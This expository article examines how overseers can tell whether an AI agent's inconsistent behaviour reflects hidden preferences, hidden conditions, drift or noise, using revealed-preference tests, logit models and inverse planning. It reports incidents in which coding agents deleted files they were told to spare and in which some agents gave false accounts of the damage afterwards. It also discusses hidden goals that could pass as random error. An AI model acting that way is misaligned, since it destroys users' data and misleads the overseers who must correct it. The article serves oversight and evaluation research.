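# Interpreting Inconsistent AI Behaviour: Hidden Preferences or Unpredictable Noise

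## What inconsistent behaviour can mean

An AI system built on a language model may do a job properly one day and do damage the next, even when given the same request. The people who oversee such systems have to interpret the difference. It may come from a goal that the system pursues imperfectly, from a rule that depends on some circumstance nobody recorded, or from no goal at all. The methods for telling these explanations apart come from machine learning, statistics and economics, which has long studied inconsistent human choices. These methods matter most for agents, programs in which a language model decides which tools to use (a command line, a mailbox, a browser) and acts on the results.

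Suppose a user asks a coding agent to tidy a project folder but keep one particular file. A tester runs this task 100 times, each time from what looks like the same starting state. The agent keeps the file in 92 runs and deletes it in 8. Whoever is responsible for the agent (the overseer) wants to know what the agent is trying to do and how often it will delete the file in future.

Something close to this seems to have happened. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* recounts how a developer gave an AI coding agent 11 repair jobs and told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten went smoothly. In the last, the agent cleaned out a test environment that contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to another place on the disk. It followed them into the live files and deleted 48,218 of them in under two minutes. The story rests on a Reddit post that no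 longer exists and describes a single run of the failed job, so we can't tell from it whether the agent would do the same at every junction or had one bad run. How an agent behaves afterwards is not much help either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 207 incidents and exploits in which agents damaged or leaked files. Among the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68%, apologised in 21% and gave a false account in 11%.

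### Policies, logits and temperature

The 100 runs are a sample from the agent's policy, the rule that maps each situation to an action or to probabilities over actions. We write π(a | s) for the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s. A policy is stochastic if it gives more than one action a positive probability in the same situation. If all 100 runs put the agent in exactly the same situation s, its policy is stochastic and π(delete | s) is about 0.08.

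Language models normally act stochastically because of the way they produce text. They write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step the model computes a raw score, the logit, for every token that could come next. Software then turns the logits into probabilities and draws one token at random. The usual formula is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where z_i is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, the setting that controls how widely the sampled outputs spread around the highest-scored one. Suppose, to keep things simple, that the fate of the file hangs on one token, "keep" or "delete", and that "keep" has the higher logit by 2.44. At T = 1 the agent deletes the file in 8% of runs. At T = 0.5 the rate falls to about 0.75%, and at T = 2 it rises to about 23%. At temperature 0 the software always takes the top token, a procedure that engineers call greedy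 decoding, and the file is safe. The logits are the same in all four settings. A measured rate of 8% is therefore partly a fact about the model and partly a fact about a setting that somebody chose.

### Where the variation comes from

Agents can behave inconsistently even at temperature 0, so token sampling is not the only source of variation. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate a desktop through screenshots, clicks and typing. One strong agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-5, solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts but only about 36% in all ten. The researchers also tested three smaller models with sampling switched off. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose for two of the models (from 12.5% to 18.0% and from 15.2% to 20.5%) and fell for the third (from 22.2% to 16.6%). All three still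 sometimes failed tasks that they could solve. Some of the remaining variation came from the environment. Purely cosmetic changes to the screen lowered the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three runs from 61.2% to 55.7%.

The wording and order of a prompt are a separate source of inconsistency, which repeating the same prompt will not reveal. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the separator between the examples in a prompt can move a model's accuracy by 30 points. *When Stability Fails* (2026) describes models picking 20 genes from the same data under two prompts with nearly the same meaning. Even when each prompt gave very stable lists over repeated runs, the lists from the two prompts could differ. The two lists were almost identical for some models but had hardly any genes in common for others.

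Earlier context also affects behaviour, even when it is irrelevant to the decision. In *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026), negative material in the context made models more cautious on average, and positive material made them less cautious. Swapping the order of the answer options changed the size of the effect, and the average response of one model, Gemma, to negative material reversed direction between some prompt formats. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested 15 models with instructions given either whole or in pieces over several turns. When the instructions came in pieces, the models' aptitude fell by 16% on average, while their unreliability, the gap between good and bad runs, rose by 112%. For a fixed instruction, the best and worst runs differed by 50 percentage points on average.

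Small differences grow over long chains of reasoning or action. An agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fatal error at each step has about an 8% chance of making one within 83 steps, which would be enough to produce the tester's result. Inconsistent results tend to occur on borderline tasks. *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, ran one mid-range model through 32 scenarios five times under identical settings. The model passed 15 scenarios every time and failed one every time, while its results on the other 16 varied between runs. The overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, so anyone who looked only at that score would have missed the variation in individual scenarios.

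Inconsistent behaviour can also come from numerical differences between machines. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word, on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size (how many requests the hardware handles together). In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another configuration, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers diverged from that word on. For one small reasoning model, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems varied across the configurations with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. This variation vanished when the model ran with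 32-bit arithmetic instead of the common 16-bit format.

### Preference and noise

A preference is a disposition to choose one thing over another. The word implies nothing about consciousness or feeling, and an agent can have a preference without always acting on it. For example, an agent that keeps a file in 92 of 100 runs may well prefer to keep it. Noise is variation that no feature of the situation explains.

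That definition leaves open who is looking for the explanation. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, illustrates this by explaining why commercial language models give varying answers even at temperature 0. Yuan and colleagues had pointed to the unpredictable order in which parallel computations finish. Thinking Machines argues that this plays no part when a language model is running normally, and that the main cause is the load on the server. When more people send requests, the server groups them into larger batches, which changes the order in which numbers are added and occasionally changes which token scores highest. Somebody with the server's full list of requests could reproduce every answer exactly, but for a user who sees only their own request, the variation is chance. Token sampling is similar, since the "random" draw comes from a pseudorandom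 number generator that starts from a seed, and anyone who has the seed and can repeat the computation exactly can predict the draw.

A tester who calls the 8 deletions noise is therefore claiming that nothing in the records separates them from the other 92 runs. With better records, the tester may find a difference. It is just as easy to make the opposite error and see a pattern in chance events. A tester who compares 50 unrelated features of the runs should expect two or three to show a "significant" link with the deletions at the usual 5% level, even if every deletion happened by chance.

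### Four cases

Answering one of the overseer's two questions does not answer the other. Whether or not an agent has a goal, how often it behaved a certain way in the past may or may not predict how often it will do so in the future.

| Case | Is there a goal behind the choice? | Does the measured frequency hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy preference | Yes | Yes, under the same conditions |
| Fair coin | No | Yes |
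| Hidden condition | Yes | Only while the condition stays as common as it was |
| Drift | No | No |

With a *noisy preference*, the agent is steadily disposed to keep the file but deletes it by mistake in about 8% of runs. Most of its choices reflect its goal. The error rate is also roughly predictable if the runs are independent and the process does not change, since 8 deletions in 100 runs are consistent with a true rate between about 4% and 15%.

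The *fair coin* case uses a slightly different task, in which the user asks the agent to delete one of two identical copies and it picks each copy in half the runs. Its choices reveal no goal that favours either copy, yet their frequency is easy to forecast. In 100 further runs, there is about a 96% probability that the agent will pick the left-hand copy between 40 and 60 times. Predictability alone is therefore not evidence of purpose. A count alone also cannot always distinguish a coin from a preference, since a coin weighted to land on "delete" 8 times in 100 produces the same count as the noisy preference. A preference, unlike a coin, carries over to other choices and shifts in an orderly way when the options change. Economists make this idea precise with random utility models, in which each option has a value plus a random disturbance.

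Behaviour can also look random in one respect and follow a rule in another. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, tested 17 models on clinical questions. Models that had at first declined to answer later switched to correct and to incorrect suggestions at nearly the same rate, up to 50%. These switches look almost random with respect to the truth, but they would also fit a disposition to go along with whatever the user suggested last.

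In the *hidden condition*, the agent deletes the file whenever the disk is nearly full, and never otherwise. The tester believed that all 100 runs started from the same state, but other programs were using the disk, and it was nearly full in 8 of the runs. The agent has a goal, to free up space, and always acts on it. The 8% deletion rate measures how often the disk was nearly full during the test. On a machine whose disk is always nearly full, the agent will delete the file every time.

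The nearest evidence for this case is in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026), which reconstructed reported failures of AI agents offline. Each reconstruction was paired with a control meant to lack only the hazard blamed for the harm, such as a test suite that shares a database with the live site. Across 108 reconstructions, five current models caused harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of runs without it. The overall rate with the hazard was 18% for one of the models, GPT-5.6-luna. The researchers then repeated 15 of the reconstructions at least 30 times each with that model. It caused harm in at least 90% of runs in seven of them, in no runs in five, and in 40% to 70% of runs in the other three. An overseer who could not see which hazard was present would have recorded a moderate, random-looking rate of carelessness. The experiment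 does not show that the agents had a hidden goal, and mostly they seem to have missed the danger, but it shows that an average over unseen conditions can be far from the rate in any one of them.

*Drift* is the case in which the answer to both questions is no. Suppose the agent deletes the file once in the first 50 runs and seven times in the last 50, and its other choices also change in ways that no aim would explain. The average of 8% then describes neither half of the test, and there is no reason to expect it in the next 100 runs. Good evidence of drift is hard to find. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports two campaigns of repeated runs with the same model, Sonnet, in the same configuration. Outcomes varied between repeats on 25.3% of tasks in a campaign of 87 tasks, and on 46.0% in another campaign that used 50 of the same tasks. If those 50 had been chosen at random, about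 13 would be expected to vary, but 23 did. The agent may have changed between the campaigns, or the 50 tasks may have been harder to do consistently, and the two totals are not enough to tell which.

The diagnosis matters because the remedies differ. An overseer can guard against random slips by lowering the temperature, keeping backups or requiring a person's approval before any deletion. A confused agent needs the missing fact at the right moment. Wang and colleagues tested situations where five models still had harm rates of 67% to 80% when the user's message repeated the rule. In those situations, a note after each tool output that named the hazard and its consequence cut harm by Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 1 run in 40. Neither remedy would remove a hidden goal, since the agent would already know what it was doing, so the overseer would have to retrain it or take it out of service. The researchers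 also returned to the first harmful step in 208 harmful runs and let the same model choose again, five times with the context unchanged and then with one thing edited. Only 14 of the runs were rare slips. In 53, a warning about the hazard at least halved the harm, whether it came early or late. In another 42, the model had the hazard in view and took the step anyway, and no edit made enough difference. Those 42 do not prove a destructive aim, and chance slips are probably under-represented because every run came from a scene built around a known hazard. Still, lowering the temperature would have been the wrong remedy for most of the 208 runs.

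## Choice theory: testing whether inconsistent choices fit a preference

Since the 1930s, economists have tested whether a record of choices fits a stable preference. Their methods require only a record of which options the agent had each time and which one it chose, so they apply to an AI agent as readily as to a shopper. The first tests assumed that the agent never makes mistakes. Later tests allowed for some randomness in choice, which better describes the coding agent that keeps a file in 92 runs and deletes it in 8.

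### From Samuelson to Afriat

In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed studying consumers through what they buy, without making claims about their thoughts. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when a second would have cost no more, the purchase reveals a preference for the first. A revealed preference differs from a stated preference, which an agent reports when asked and need not act on. Samuelson's condition compared baskets in pairs. A shopper who buys the first when the second is affordable should not later buy the second when the first is affordable. In *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2022) trace the method from Samuelson to Sydney Afriat, who worked out in 1967 what a finite list of purchases can establish, and to Hal Varian, who refined the result in 1982.

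To state the modern condition, suppose that on occasion t the agent faces prices p_t and buys the basket x_t. Both are lists with one number for each good, and p_t · x_t is the total cost. We write

x_t R x_s if p_t · x_s ≤ p_t · x_t

x_t P x_s if p_t · x_s < p_t · x_t

In the first line the agent bought x_t although x_s cost no more, so x_t must rank at least as high. In the second, x_s was strictly cheaper. The agent could have had x_s with money left over for something extra, so x_t must rank higher. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids any chain of purchases in which

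x_1 R x_2 R … R x_k and also x_k P x_1

Such a chain would put the first basket at least level with the last, and the last strictly above the first.

Afriat's theorem connects this condition to the existence of a goal. In the version that Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) give in their survey *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, the following statements are equivalent for any finite list of purchases:

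1. The purchases satisfy GARP.
2. There are numbers u_t and positive numbers λ_t such that u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t p_t · (x_s − x_t) for every pair of occasions s and t.
3. There is a continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function U such that every basket x_t has the highest U of all the baskets the agent could afford at the time.

A utility function is a rule that gives each basket a score. In the second statement, u_t is the score of the basket the agent bought on occasion t, and λ_t measures how much an extra unit of money would have added to that score. Because the inequalities are linear, a computer can check them quickly. An agent with a utility function satisfies GARP because a score that falls or stays level at every step of a cycle cannot end higher than it began. Surprisingly, the converse also holds. If the purchases contain no forbidden cycle, some utility function explains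 all of them, so no further test of the same data could show that the agent was not maximising something.

The utility function must be "strictly increasing" because, as Dziewulski and colleagues point out, a constant function, which gives every basket the same score, "explains" any purchases. Choices can fail the test only because it assumes that more of a good is better. Testing an AI agent's choices between files or actions requires a different assumption, which later versions of the theorem allow. For choices between lotteries, for example, a tester can assume that the agent prefers one lottery to another if it has a better chance of reaching each payout level.

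### Measuring a contradiction

Suppose an AI agent orders coffee and tea for an office. When coffee costs 2 and tea costs 1, it buys 4 units of coffee and 1 of tea, which we write as (4,1). When coffee costs 1 and tea costs 2, it buys (1,4). Each order costs 9:

| Prices (coffee, tea) | Cost of (4,1) | Cost of (1,4) | What the agent buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2,1) | 9 | 6 | (4,1) |
| (1,2) | 6 | 9 | (1,4) |

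On the first occasion the agent spent 9 on (4,1) when it could have bought (1,4) for 6, so it strictly prefers (4,1). On the second it spent 9 on (1,4) when it could have bought (4,1) for 6, so it strictly prefers (1,4). No strictly increasing utility function explains both choices.

GARP gives only a yes or a no, and almost any long record of real choices will contain some slip. Afriat therefore proposed a measure of how badly the choices fail, the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). To compute it, we shrink every budget by a factor e between 0 and 1 and count x_t as preferred to x_s only if

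p_t · x_s ≤ e (p_t · x_t)

The index is the largest e at which the remaining comparisons satisfy GARP (strictly, the upper limit of such values). In the example, each comparison counts only if 6 ≤ 9e. Both comparisons count and contradict each other when e is above 6/9, and neither counts when e is below 6/9, so the index is 6/9, or about 0.67. An agent with no violations scores 1.

A score of 0.8 means only that some utility function exists under which the agent could never have done better while spending 20% less. *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021) argues that many studies are wrong to interpret this score as a sign that the agent wastes 20% of its money. Waste implies that the agent could have achieved the same thing for less money, but an agent that violates GARP has no utility function that defines "the same thing". In one of the paper's examples,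 an agent with a score of 0.8 makes two purchases and could have bought the same two baskets, each at the other's prices, for 35% less.

Echenique's other objection is that the index depends on the worst contradiction in the data and ignores how often it occurs. This objection matters more for telling a slip from a switching rule. In his example, two shoppers have the same two conflicting preferences. Over ten periods, Alice follows the first preference nine times and the second once, while Bob alternates between them. Alice seems to have a steady goal and one lapse, and Bob seems to follow a rule of switching every period, but both score 0.8.

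Other measures do better here. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), which applied these methods to a language model, lists several, including the Houtman-Maks index. This index is based on the largest set of choices that a single preference can explain. For Alice that set contains nine of the ten choices, and for Bob only five. Another is the money pump index, which measures how much money a trader could make from the agent's contradictory choices. If a trader bought each of the office agent's two baskets at the prices where it cost 6 and sold it to the agent for 9, the trader would gain 6 on sales of 18.

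Andrews (2026) notes a technical flaw in the CCEI in *Revealed Rationality*: it can equal 1 even though GARP fails, if one of the baskets in the cycle costs exactly as much as the basket the agent chose over it. Shrinking the budget even slightly removes that comparison and with it the evidence of a violation. Andrews proves that such ties almost never occur when the tester draws prices at random from a continuous range.

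### Tests that random choices pass

An agent may get a perfect score on a consistency test only because the test was easy. Gauthier and colleagues compare a shopper who makes ten consistent purchases to a student who passes a ten-question multiple-choice exam by guessing. To judge how strongly a pass supports a stable preference, we need to know the test's power, which is the probability that an agent without a stable preference would fail.

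Computing the test's power requires a model of how such an agent would choose. Gary Becker suggested in 1962 that economists consider consumers who choose at random, and Stephen Bronars turned this into a standard check in 1987. He simulated shoppers who spend their whole budget and are equally likely to pick any point on the budget line, then counted how often they violated the axiom.

We can do the same for the office agent. On the first budget, it can afford its chosen basket again at the second prices only if it bought at least 3 units of coffee. The maximum is 4.5, so a random shopper buys that much a third of the time. The second budget is symmetric. A contradiction requires both choices to fall in these ranges, and the probability of that is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. A random shopper therefore passes this test 89% of the time, so a pass would be almost no evidence that the agent's choices fit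 a preference, though a failure would still be informative.

*The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (Crawford and Tian, 2026) shows that random choices pass a GARP test more easily when there are more goods to choose from. In its example with two budgets, random choices pass 82% of the time with two goods and about 95% with three. If the number of budgets stays fixed and prices vary enough between goods, the pass rate approaches 100% exponentially fast as goods are added. This happens because a contradiction requires at least one lopsided purchase, in which the agent spends unusually much on the goods whose relative prices favour the cycle. A shopper who spreads money at random over hundreds of goods almost never makes such a purchase. An AI purchasing agent with a large catalogue could therefore pass a GARP test without having any preference.

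A tester can make the test harder to pass at random by adding more budgets that cross each other. This is convenient with language models because, as Andrews observes, synthetic choice problems and answers to them are easy to produce in large numbers. The tester can also subtract the random pass rate from the agent's result, as the economist Reinhard Selten proposed. An agent that passed the coffee and tea test would then score only 1 − 0.89 = 0.11, because random choices would usually pass it too.

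### Adding chance to choice

GARP also ignores how often an agent makes each choice when the same question is repeated, even though these frequencies are the most informative part of the record. If an agent keeps a file in 92 runs and deletes it in 8, each choice reveals that the option it took was at least as good as the other, so together they imply that the agent is indifferent. A 50:50 split would lead to the same conclusion.

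The psychologist Louis Thurstone had already developed a theory that uses them. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), he supposed that each option has a typical value, that the value a person perceives varies around it from one occasion to the next, and that the person picks whichever option seems better at the time. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the probability of choosing A over B is

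P(A over B) = Φ((v_A − v_B) / σ)

where v_A and v_B are the typical values, σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two disturbances, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is a random utility model, since the person chooses the option with the highest total of value and disturbance.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a simpler formula in *Rank Analysis of Incomplete Block Designs* (1952). They gave each option a positive strength w and set P(A over B) = w_A / (w_A + w_B). Duncan Luce extended the formula to menus of any size in *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959), where the probability of an option is its strength divided by the sum of all the strengths. He derived it from the assumption that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on the menu, a property now called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the early 1970s Daniel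 McFadden linked this approach to random utility and turned it into a practical tool for estimating, for example, how travellers weigh time against money. If we write the strength as w = exp(v / b), we get the logit formula

P(i) = exp(v_i / b) / Σ_j exp(v_j / b)

where v_i is the value of option i and b is the scale of the noise.

A logit model uses choices on some pairs to predict choices on others. Suppose an agent chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. The formula gives a value gap of one noise unit for each pair, so the gap between A and C should be two units, and the agent should choose A over C about 88% of the time. A tester can fit the model to the first two pairs and check its prediction on the third. If a separate weighted coin settled each pair, the first two results would not help predict the third.

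The formula cannot separate the strength of a preference from the amount of noise. With two options it becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v_A − v_B) / b))

A value gap of 1 with noise 1 gives a choice probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 73%. A gap of 2 with noise 2 gives the same probability, because it depends only on the ratio of gap to noise. The first agent cares half as much about the difference and chooses twice as carefully, but repeating the choice can't distinguish it from the second. We can still compare gaps between pairs if the noise stays the same, so an agent that chooses A over B 73% of the time and C over D 88% of the time has a gap twice as large in the second pair.

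Luce's assumption about irrelevant alternatives can also fail. In a well-known example, a commuter takes the car half the time and a red bus the other half. The bus company then adds an otherwise identical blue bus. The logit formula predicts that the commuter will use each of the three a third of the time, although the commuter would more naturally keep using the car half the time and split the rest between the buses. The formula makes this prediction because the logit model gives each option its own independent disturbance, while anything that makes the red bus attractive on a given day applies equally to the blue one. Other random utility models avoid this problem by allowing disturbances to be correlated.

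### Why sampling a token is a random utility model

For a language model that answers with a single token, the logit formula is more than an approximation. The software already uses the same formula, under the name softmax, to turn the model's logits z_i into probabilities at temperature T. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that drawing a token in this way is equivalent to choosing the token with the highest value of

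U_i = z_i + T ε_i

where the logits play the part of utilities, and the temperature sets the scale of the noise. The disturbances ε_i are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a draw below e is exp(−exp(−e)).

The proof takes a few steps. Token i wins if, for every other token j,

ε_j < ε_i + (z_i − z_j) / T

Suppose first that ε_i has the value e. Since the disturbances are independent, the probability that every other token loses is the product, over all j other than i, of

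exp(−exp(−e) · exp((z_j − z_i) / T))

We then average over all possible values of e, weighting each by the Gumbel density, exp(−e) · exp(−exp(−e)). The second factor of the density is exactly what the product would contain for j = i, so we can absorb it and let the product run over all tokens. This gives

P(i) = ∫ exp(−e) · exp(−K exp(−e)) de, where K = Σ_j exp((z_j − z_i) / T)

Substituting t = exp(−e) turns the integral into ∫ exp(−K t) dt from 0 to infinity, which equals 1/K. Finally,

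1/K = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

which is the softmax formula.

A person's utilities are hidden, but anyone who runs an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its internal parameters) can read its logits directly. If the model picks A over B 73% of the time at T = 1, the logit gap is 1. If it does so at T = 2, the gap is 2. With a closed model, the tester sees only sampled answers and, if the temperature is unknown, can't distinguish a small gap at a low temperature from a large gap at a high one. Even a known logit gap can't be converted directly into a difference in value. Buchanan and Foster allow for an unknown factor between the two, because one model may turn a small difference in value into a large logit gap, while another may turn a large difference in value into a small gap.

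The proof holds for any set of logits, whatever the model was trained on, so it does not show that language models have preferences. The logit of the letter "A" reflects everything that makes "A" a likely next token, which may include a habit of naming the first option. Within one prompt, the logits always form a consistent ranking because they are numbers. Evidence of a preference has to come from separate prompts, where the model's choices could conflict. Buchanan and Foster therefore tested the consistency conditions separately. They found that rankings of investment portfolios almost never formed cycles, but that adding a clearly inferior third option often changed the odds between the other two.

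Some common software settings, such as top-p sampling, also break the equivalence. Top-p sampling discards the least likely tokens before the draw, so they can never be chosen, whereas a Gumbel disturbance can occasionally lift any token to the top.

A more serious limit appears when the model reasons before it answers. Its final choice then depends on the reasoning text r that it happened to sample, and the overall probability is

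P(delete) = Σ_r P(r) · P(delete | r)

Each term on the right comes from softmax draws, but their sum does not behave like a single softmax draw. Suppose that at T = 1 an agent starts its reasoning with one of three words, which have probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. It always deletes the file after the first word and always keeps it after the other two, so it keeps the file in 60% of runs. At temperature 0 it always starts with the most likely word, so it deletes the file every time. This reversal could not happen if "keep" and "delete" were single tokens with fixed logits, because temperature can change how much more likely one token is than the other, but not which one is more likely.

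We could still convert the 60% into a logit gap of about 0.41, but that number would only summarise the runs. The model does not compute this score, and it would predict the wrong behaviour at other temperatures. Buchanan and Foster limit their claim to choices made in one token and leave open whether the same preferences persist through longer reasoning. Their proof does not cover agents that write thousands of tokens before they act. Researchers do apply the exponential formula to whole sequences of actions, calling this noisy rationality, but there the formula is an assumption about how the agent plans.

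### Cycles without irrationality

Transitivity requires that if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. An agent that usually picks A over B, B over C and C over A may have a transitive ranking on every occasion, even though its choices seem to break this rule.

Suppose a coding agent has three repair jobs and a tester asks it, two at a time, which it would do first. A third of the time it ranks the jobs by urgency, a third of the time by size and a third of the time by age:

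| Criterion | Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| Size | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| Age | C, A, B | A | C | C |

The columns show that the agent picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. The same kind of cycle can occur in elections, where it is known as Condorcet's paradox. The agent's cycle comes from averaging over three criteria, and we cannot tell from the averages whether the agent switches between them by chance or according to some condition, such as the day of the week.

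Researchers use two different tests for such data. *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires that if an agent picks A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, it also picks A over C at least half the time. The coding agent fails, since it picks A over C only a third of the time. The *triangle inequality* sets a different limit:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

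If the agent always picks one of the two options, the triangle inequality is equivalent to requiring that P(A over B), P(B over C) and P(C over A) add up to no more than 2. A transitive ranking can match at most two of those three choices, so an average over transitive rankings cannot exceed 2. The coding agent's total is exactly 2, so it passes. If it had made each choice 70% of the time, the total would have been 2.1, and no mixture of transitive rankings could have produced it. An agent can also satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but violate the triangle inequality. For example, if it picks A over B and B over C 90% of the time but A over C only half the time, 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.5 is 1.3, which is above the limit of 1. With up to five options, satisfying the triangle inequality for every set of three guarantees that some mixture of transitive rankings explains the data. More than five options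 require additional conditions.

The logit model is stricter than either test. It gives A, B and C fixed values, so the odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must multiply to 1. For the coding agent, all three odds are 2 to 1, so their product is 8. Its choices fit a mixture of preferences but not a single fixed set of values with logit noise.

These distinctions are central to a long dispute about human choice. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Amos Tversky offered people pairs of gambles from a set of five. The chance of winning rose in small steps from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. He expected people to ignore the small difference in odds between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize, but to notice the larger difference between the first and last gambles and choose the better odds, which would make their preferences cyclical. Tversky selected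 eight participants whose early answers fit this pattern, asked them about each pair 20 times, and reported that most of them violated weak stochastic transitivity.

Chance alone can produce an intransitive pattern. If an agent flips a fair coin for every choice among three pairs, its majority choices are equally likely to form any of eight patterns (ignoring ties). Two of the eight are cycles, so the agent will look intransitive in a quarter of tests. When Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed Tversky's data in 1985 with a more suitable statistical test, only one of the eight participants still showed a significant violation.

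In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued that weak stochastic transitivity was the wrong test, because mixtures of transitive rankings can violate it. They reconsidered Tversky's results and more than 20 other studies, and concluded that much of the data was consistent with people holding a transitive ranking at any given moment but sometimes changing it.

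Michael Birnbaum replied in the same year that choice percentages can also hide real intransitivity. An agent might follow the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A half the time and the reverse cycle the other half. It would be intransitive on every occasion, yet it would pick each option in each pair 50% of the time and pass both tests. Birnbaum also questioned the assumption that repeated answers are independent. A tester can partly address both points by grouping answers by session, since choices an agent makes close together in time are more likely to come from the same ranking. A tester can ask a language model about all three pairs in one conversation, although earlier answers may then influence later ones.

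### Choosing differently on purpose

All of these models treat variation as something that happens to the agent, but people sometimes vary their choices deliberately. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2017), Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva gave participants the same choices between lotteries several times. In one part of the experiment, they repeated each question several times in a row and told participants in advance that they would. A large majority still gave different answers to the same question, which forgetting or a change of taste is unlikely to explain. They did so mainly when neither lottery was clearly better, and some paid a small amount to have a coin flip decide for them.

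People can have good reasons to randomise. A goalkeeper who always dives to the left is easy to beat, and somebody who cannot decide between two investments may want a share of each. *Deliberately Stochastic* (Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, David Dillenberger, Pietro Ortoleva and Gil Riella, 2019) formally models an agent with a stable preference over lotteries, including those it can create by randomising between the options on the menu. The agent picks the lottery it likes best, and its choices look noisy because that lottery is a mixture of options.

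A tester can observe a difference between this theory and random utility. In a random utility model with fixed values, adding an option to a menu can never make an existing option more likely to be chosen, because any option that beats everything on the larger menu also beats everything on the smaller one. Economists call this property regularity, and an agent that randomises on purpose can violate it.

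Suppose option A pays $100 if it rains, option B pays $40 for certain, and nobody knows the chance of rain. An agent that dislikes unknown odds may always choose B. Then a third option, C, becomes available, which pays $100 if it stays dry. The agent can now flip a coin between A and C, which gives it a 50% chance of $100 whether or not it rains, and it may prefer this to B. If it does, adding C raises A's share of choices from zero to a half, even though C seemed to compete with A.

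A language model can violate regularity without intending to mix its choices. The draw from the softmax probabilities happens outside the model, and adding an option changes the prompt, so the model computes new logits for all the options. Option A may become more likely just because its position in the list has changed. A tester would have to vary the order of the options and use several unrelated third options before deliberate mixing became a plausible explanation. A 50:50 split on its own is also ambiguous, since training could leave a model with equal logits either because the options were equally good or because mixing them earned a higher reward.

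### What a fitted preference leaves open

If an agent's choices pass a demanding test, a tester can use the fitted utility function to predict similar choices. But Andrews stresses that many utility functions can explain the same finite set of data, and that an agent with perfectly coherent choices may still be pursuing a terrible objective.

The data also cover only the conditions under which the tester collected them. On machines with plenty of free space, the agent from the hidden-condition case would keep the file every time and pass every test described here. Its choices would fit a simple preference for keeping the file, but they would not show what it does when the disk fills up.

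A failed test can mislead in the opposite direction. Violations of GARP rule out a single fixed ranking applied without mistakes, but they are compatible with occasional slips, switching between several rankings, and deliberate mixing. Violations of the triangle inequality are stronger evidence because they rule out every mixture of transitive rankings, provided the mixture was the same for all the pairs. That condition fails if the wording of one question makes the agent more likely to think about urgency and the wording of another makes it more likely to think about size. Even a true cycle may come from a stable rule, such as the one Tversky had in mind, and an overseer who knew the rule could predict the agent's choices.

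## Inverse planning: why behaviour alone does not settle the goal

Choice theory models an agent as picking one option from a menu. In practice, an agent usually takes a long series of steps, most of which matter only because of what they lead to. Inferring the goal from those steps requires an assumption about how the agent plans, and the same behaviour can imply opposite goals under different assumptions.

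### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, engineers write down a reward function R(s, a), which assigns a number to each action a in each situation s, and a training algorithm looks for the policy that collects the most reward over time. In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer starts with a policy, or a record of behaviour, and looks for the reward function behind it. Rudolf Kalman posed a version of this problem for control systems in 1964, and Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first machine learning algorithms for it in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

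Ng and Russell assumed that the agent behaves optimally. Even then, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything, for example, makes every policy optimal. They proposed preferring reward functions under which the observed policy does much better than the alternatives. Some of the ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward doesn't change what the agent does. Observing the agent under different conditions can remove some of the rest. A delivery robot that always takes the main road may value speed or a smooth surface, and we can find out which by watching it on a day when the main road is smooth but slow. In 2016 Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed that observing an optimal agent in a rich enough set of environments can remove all but the harmless ambiguity.

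The assumption of optimal behaviour is of little use with an inconsistent agent. Under that assumption, as under GARP, an agent that goes left at the same fork 70% of the time would have to be indifferent between left and right.

### Noisy rationality

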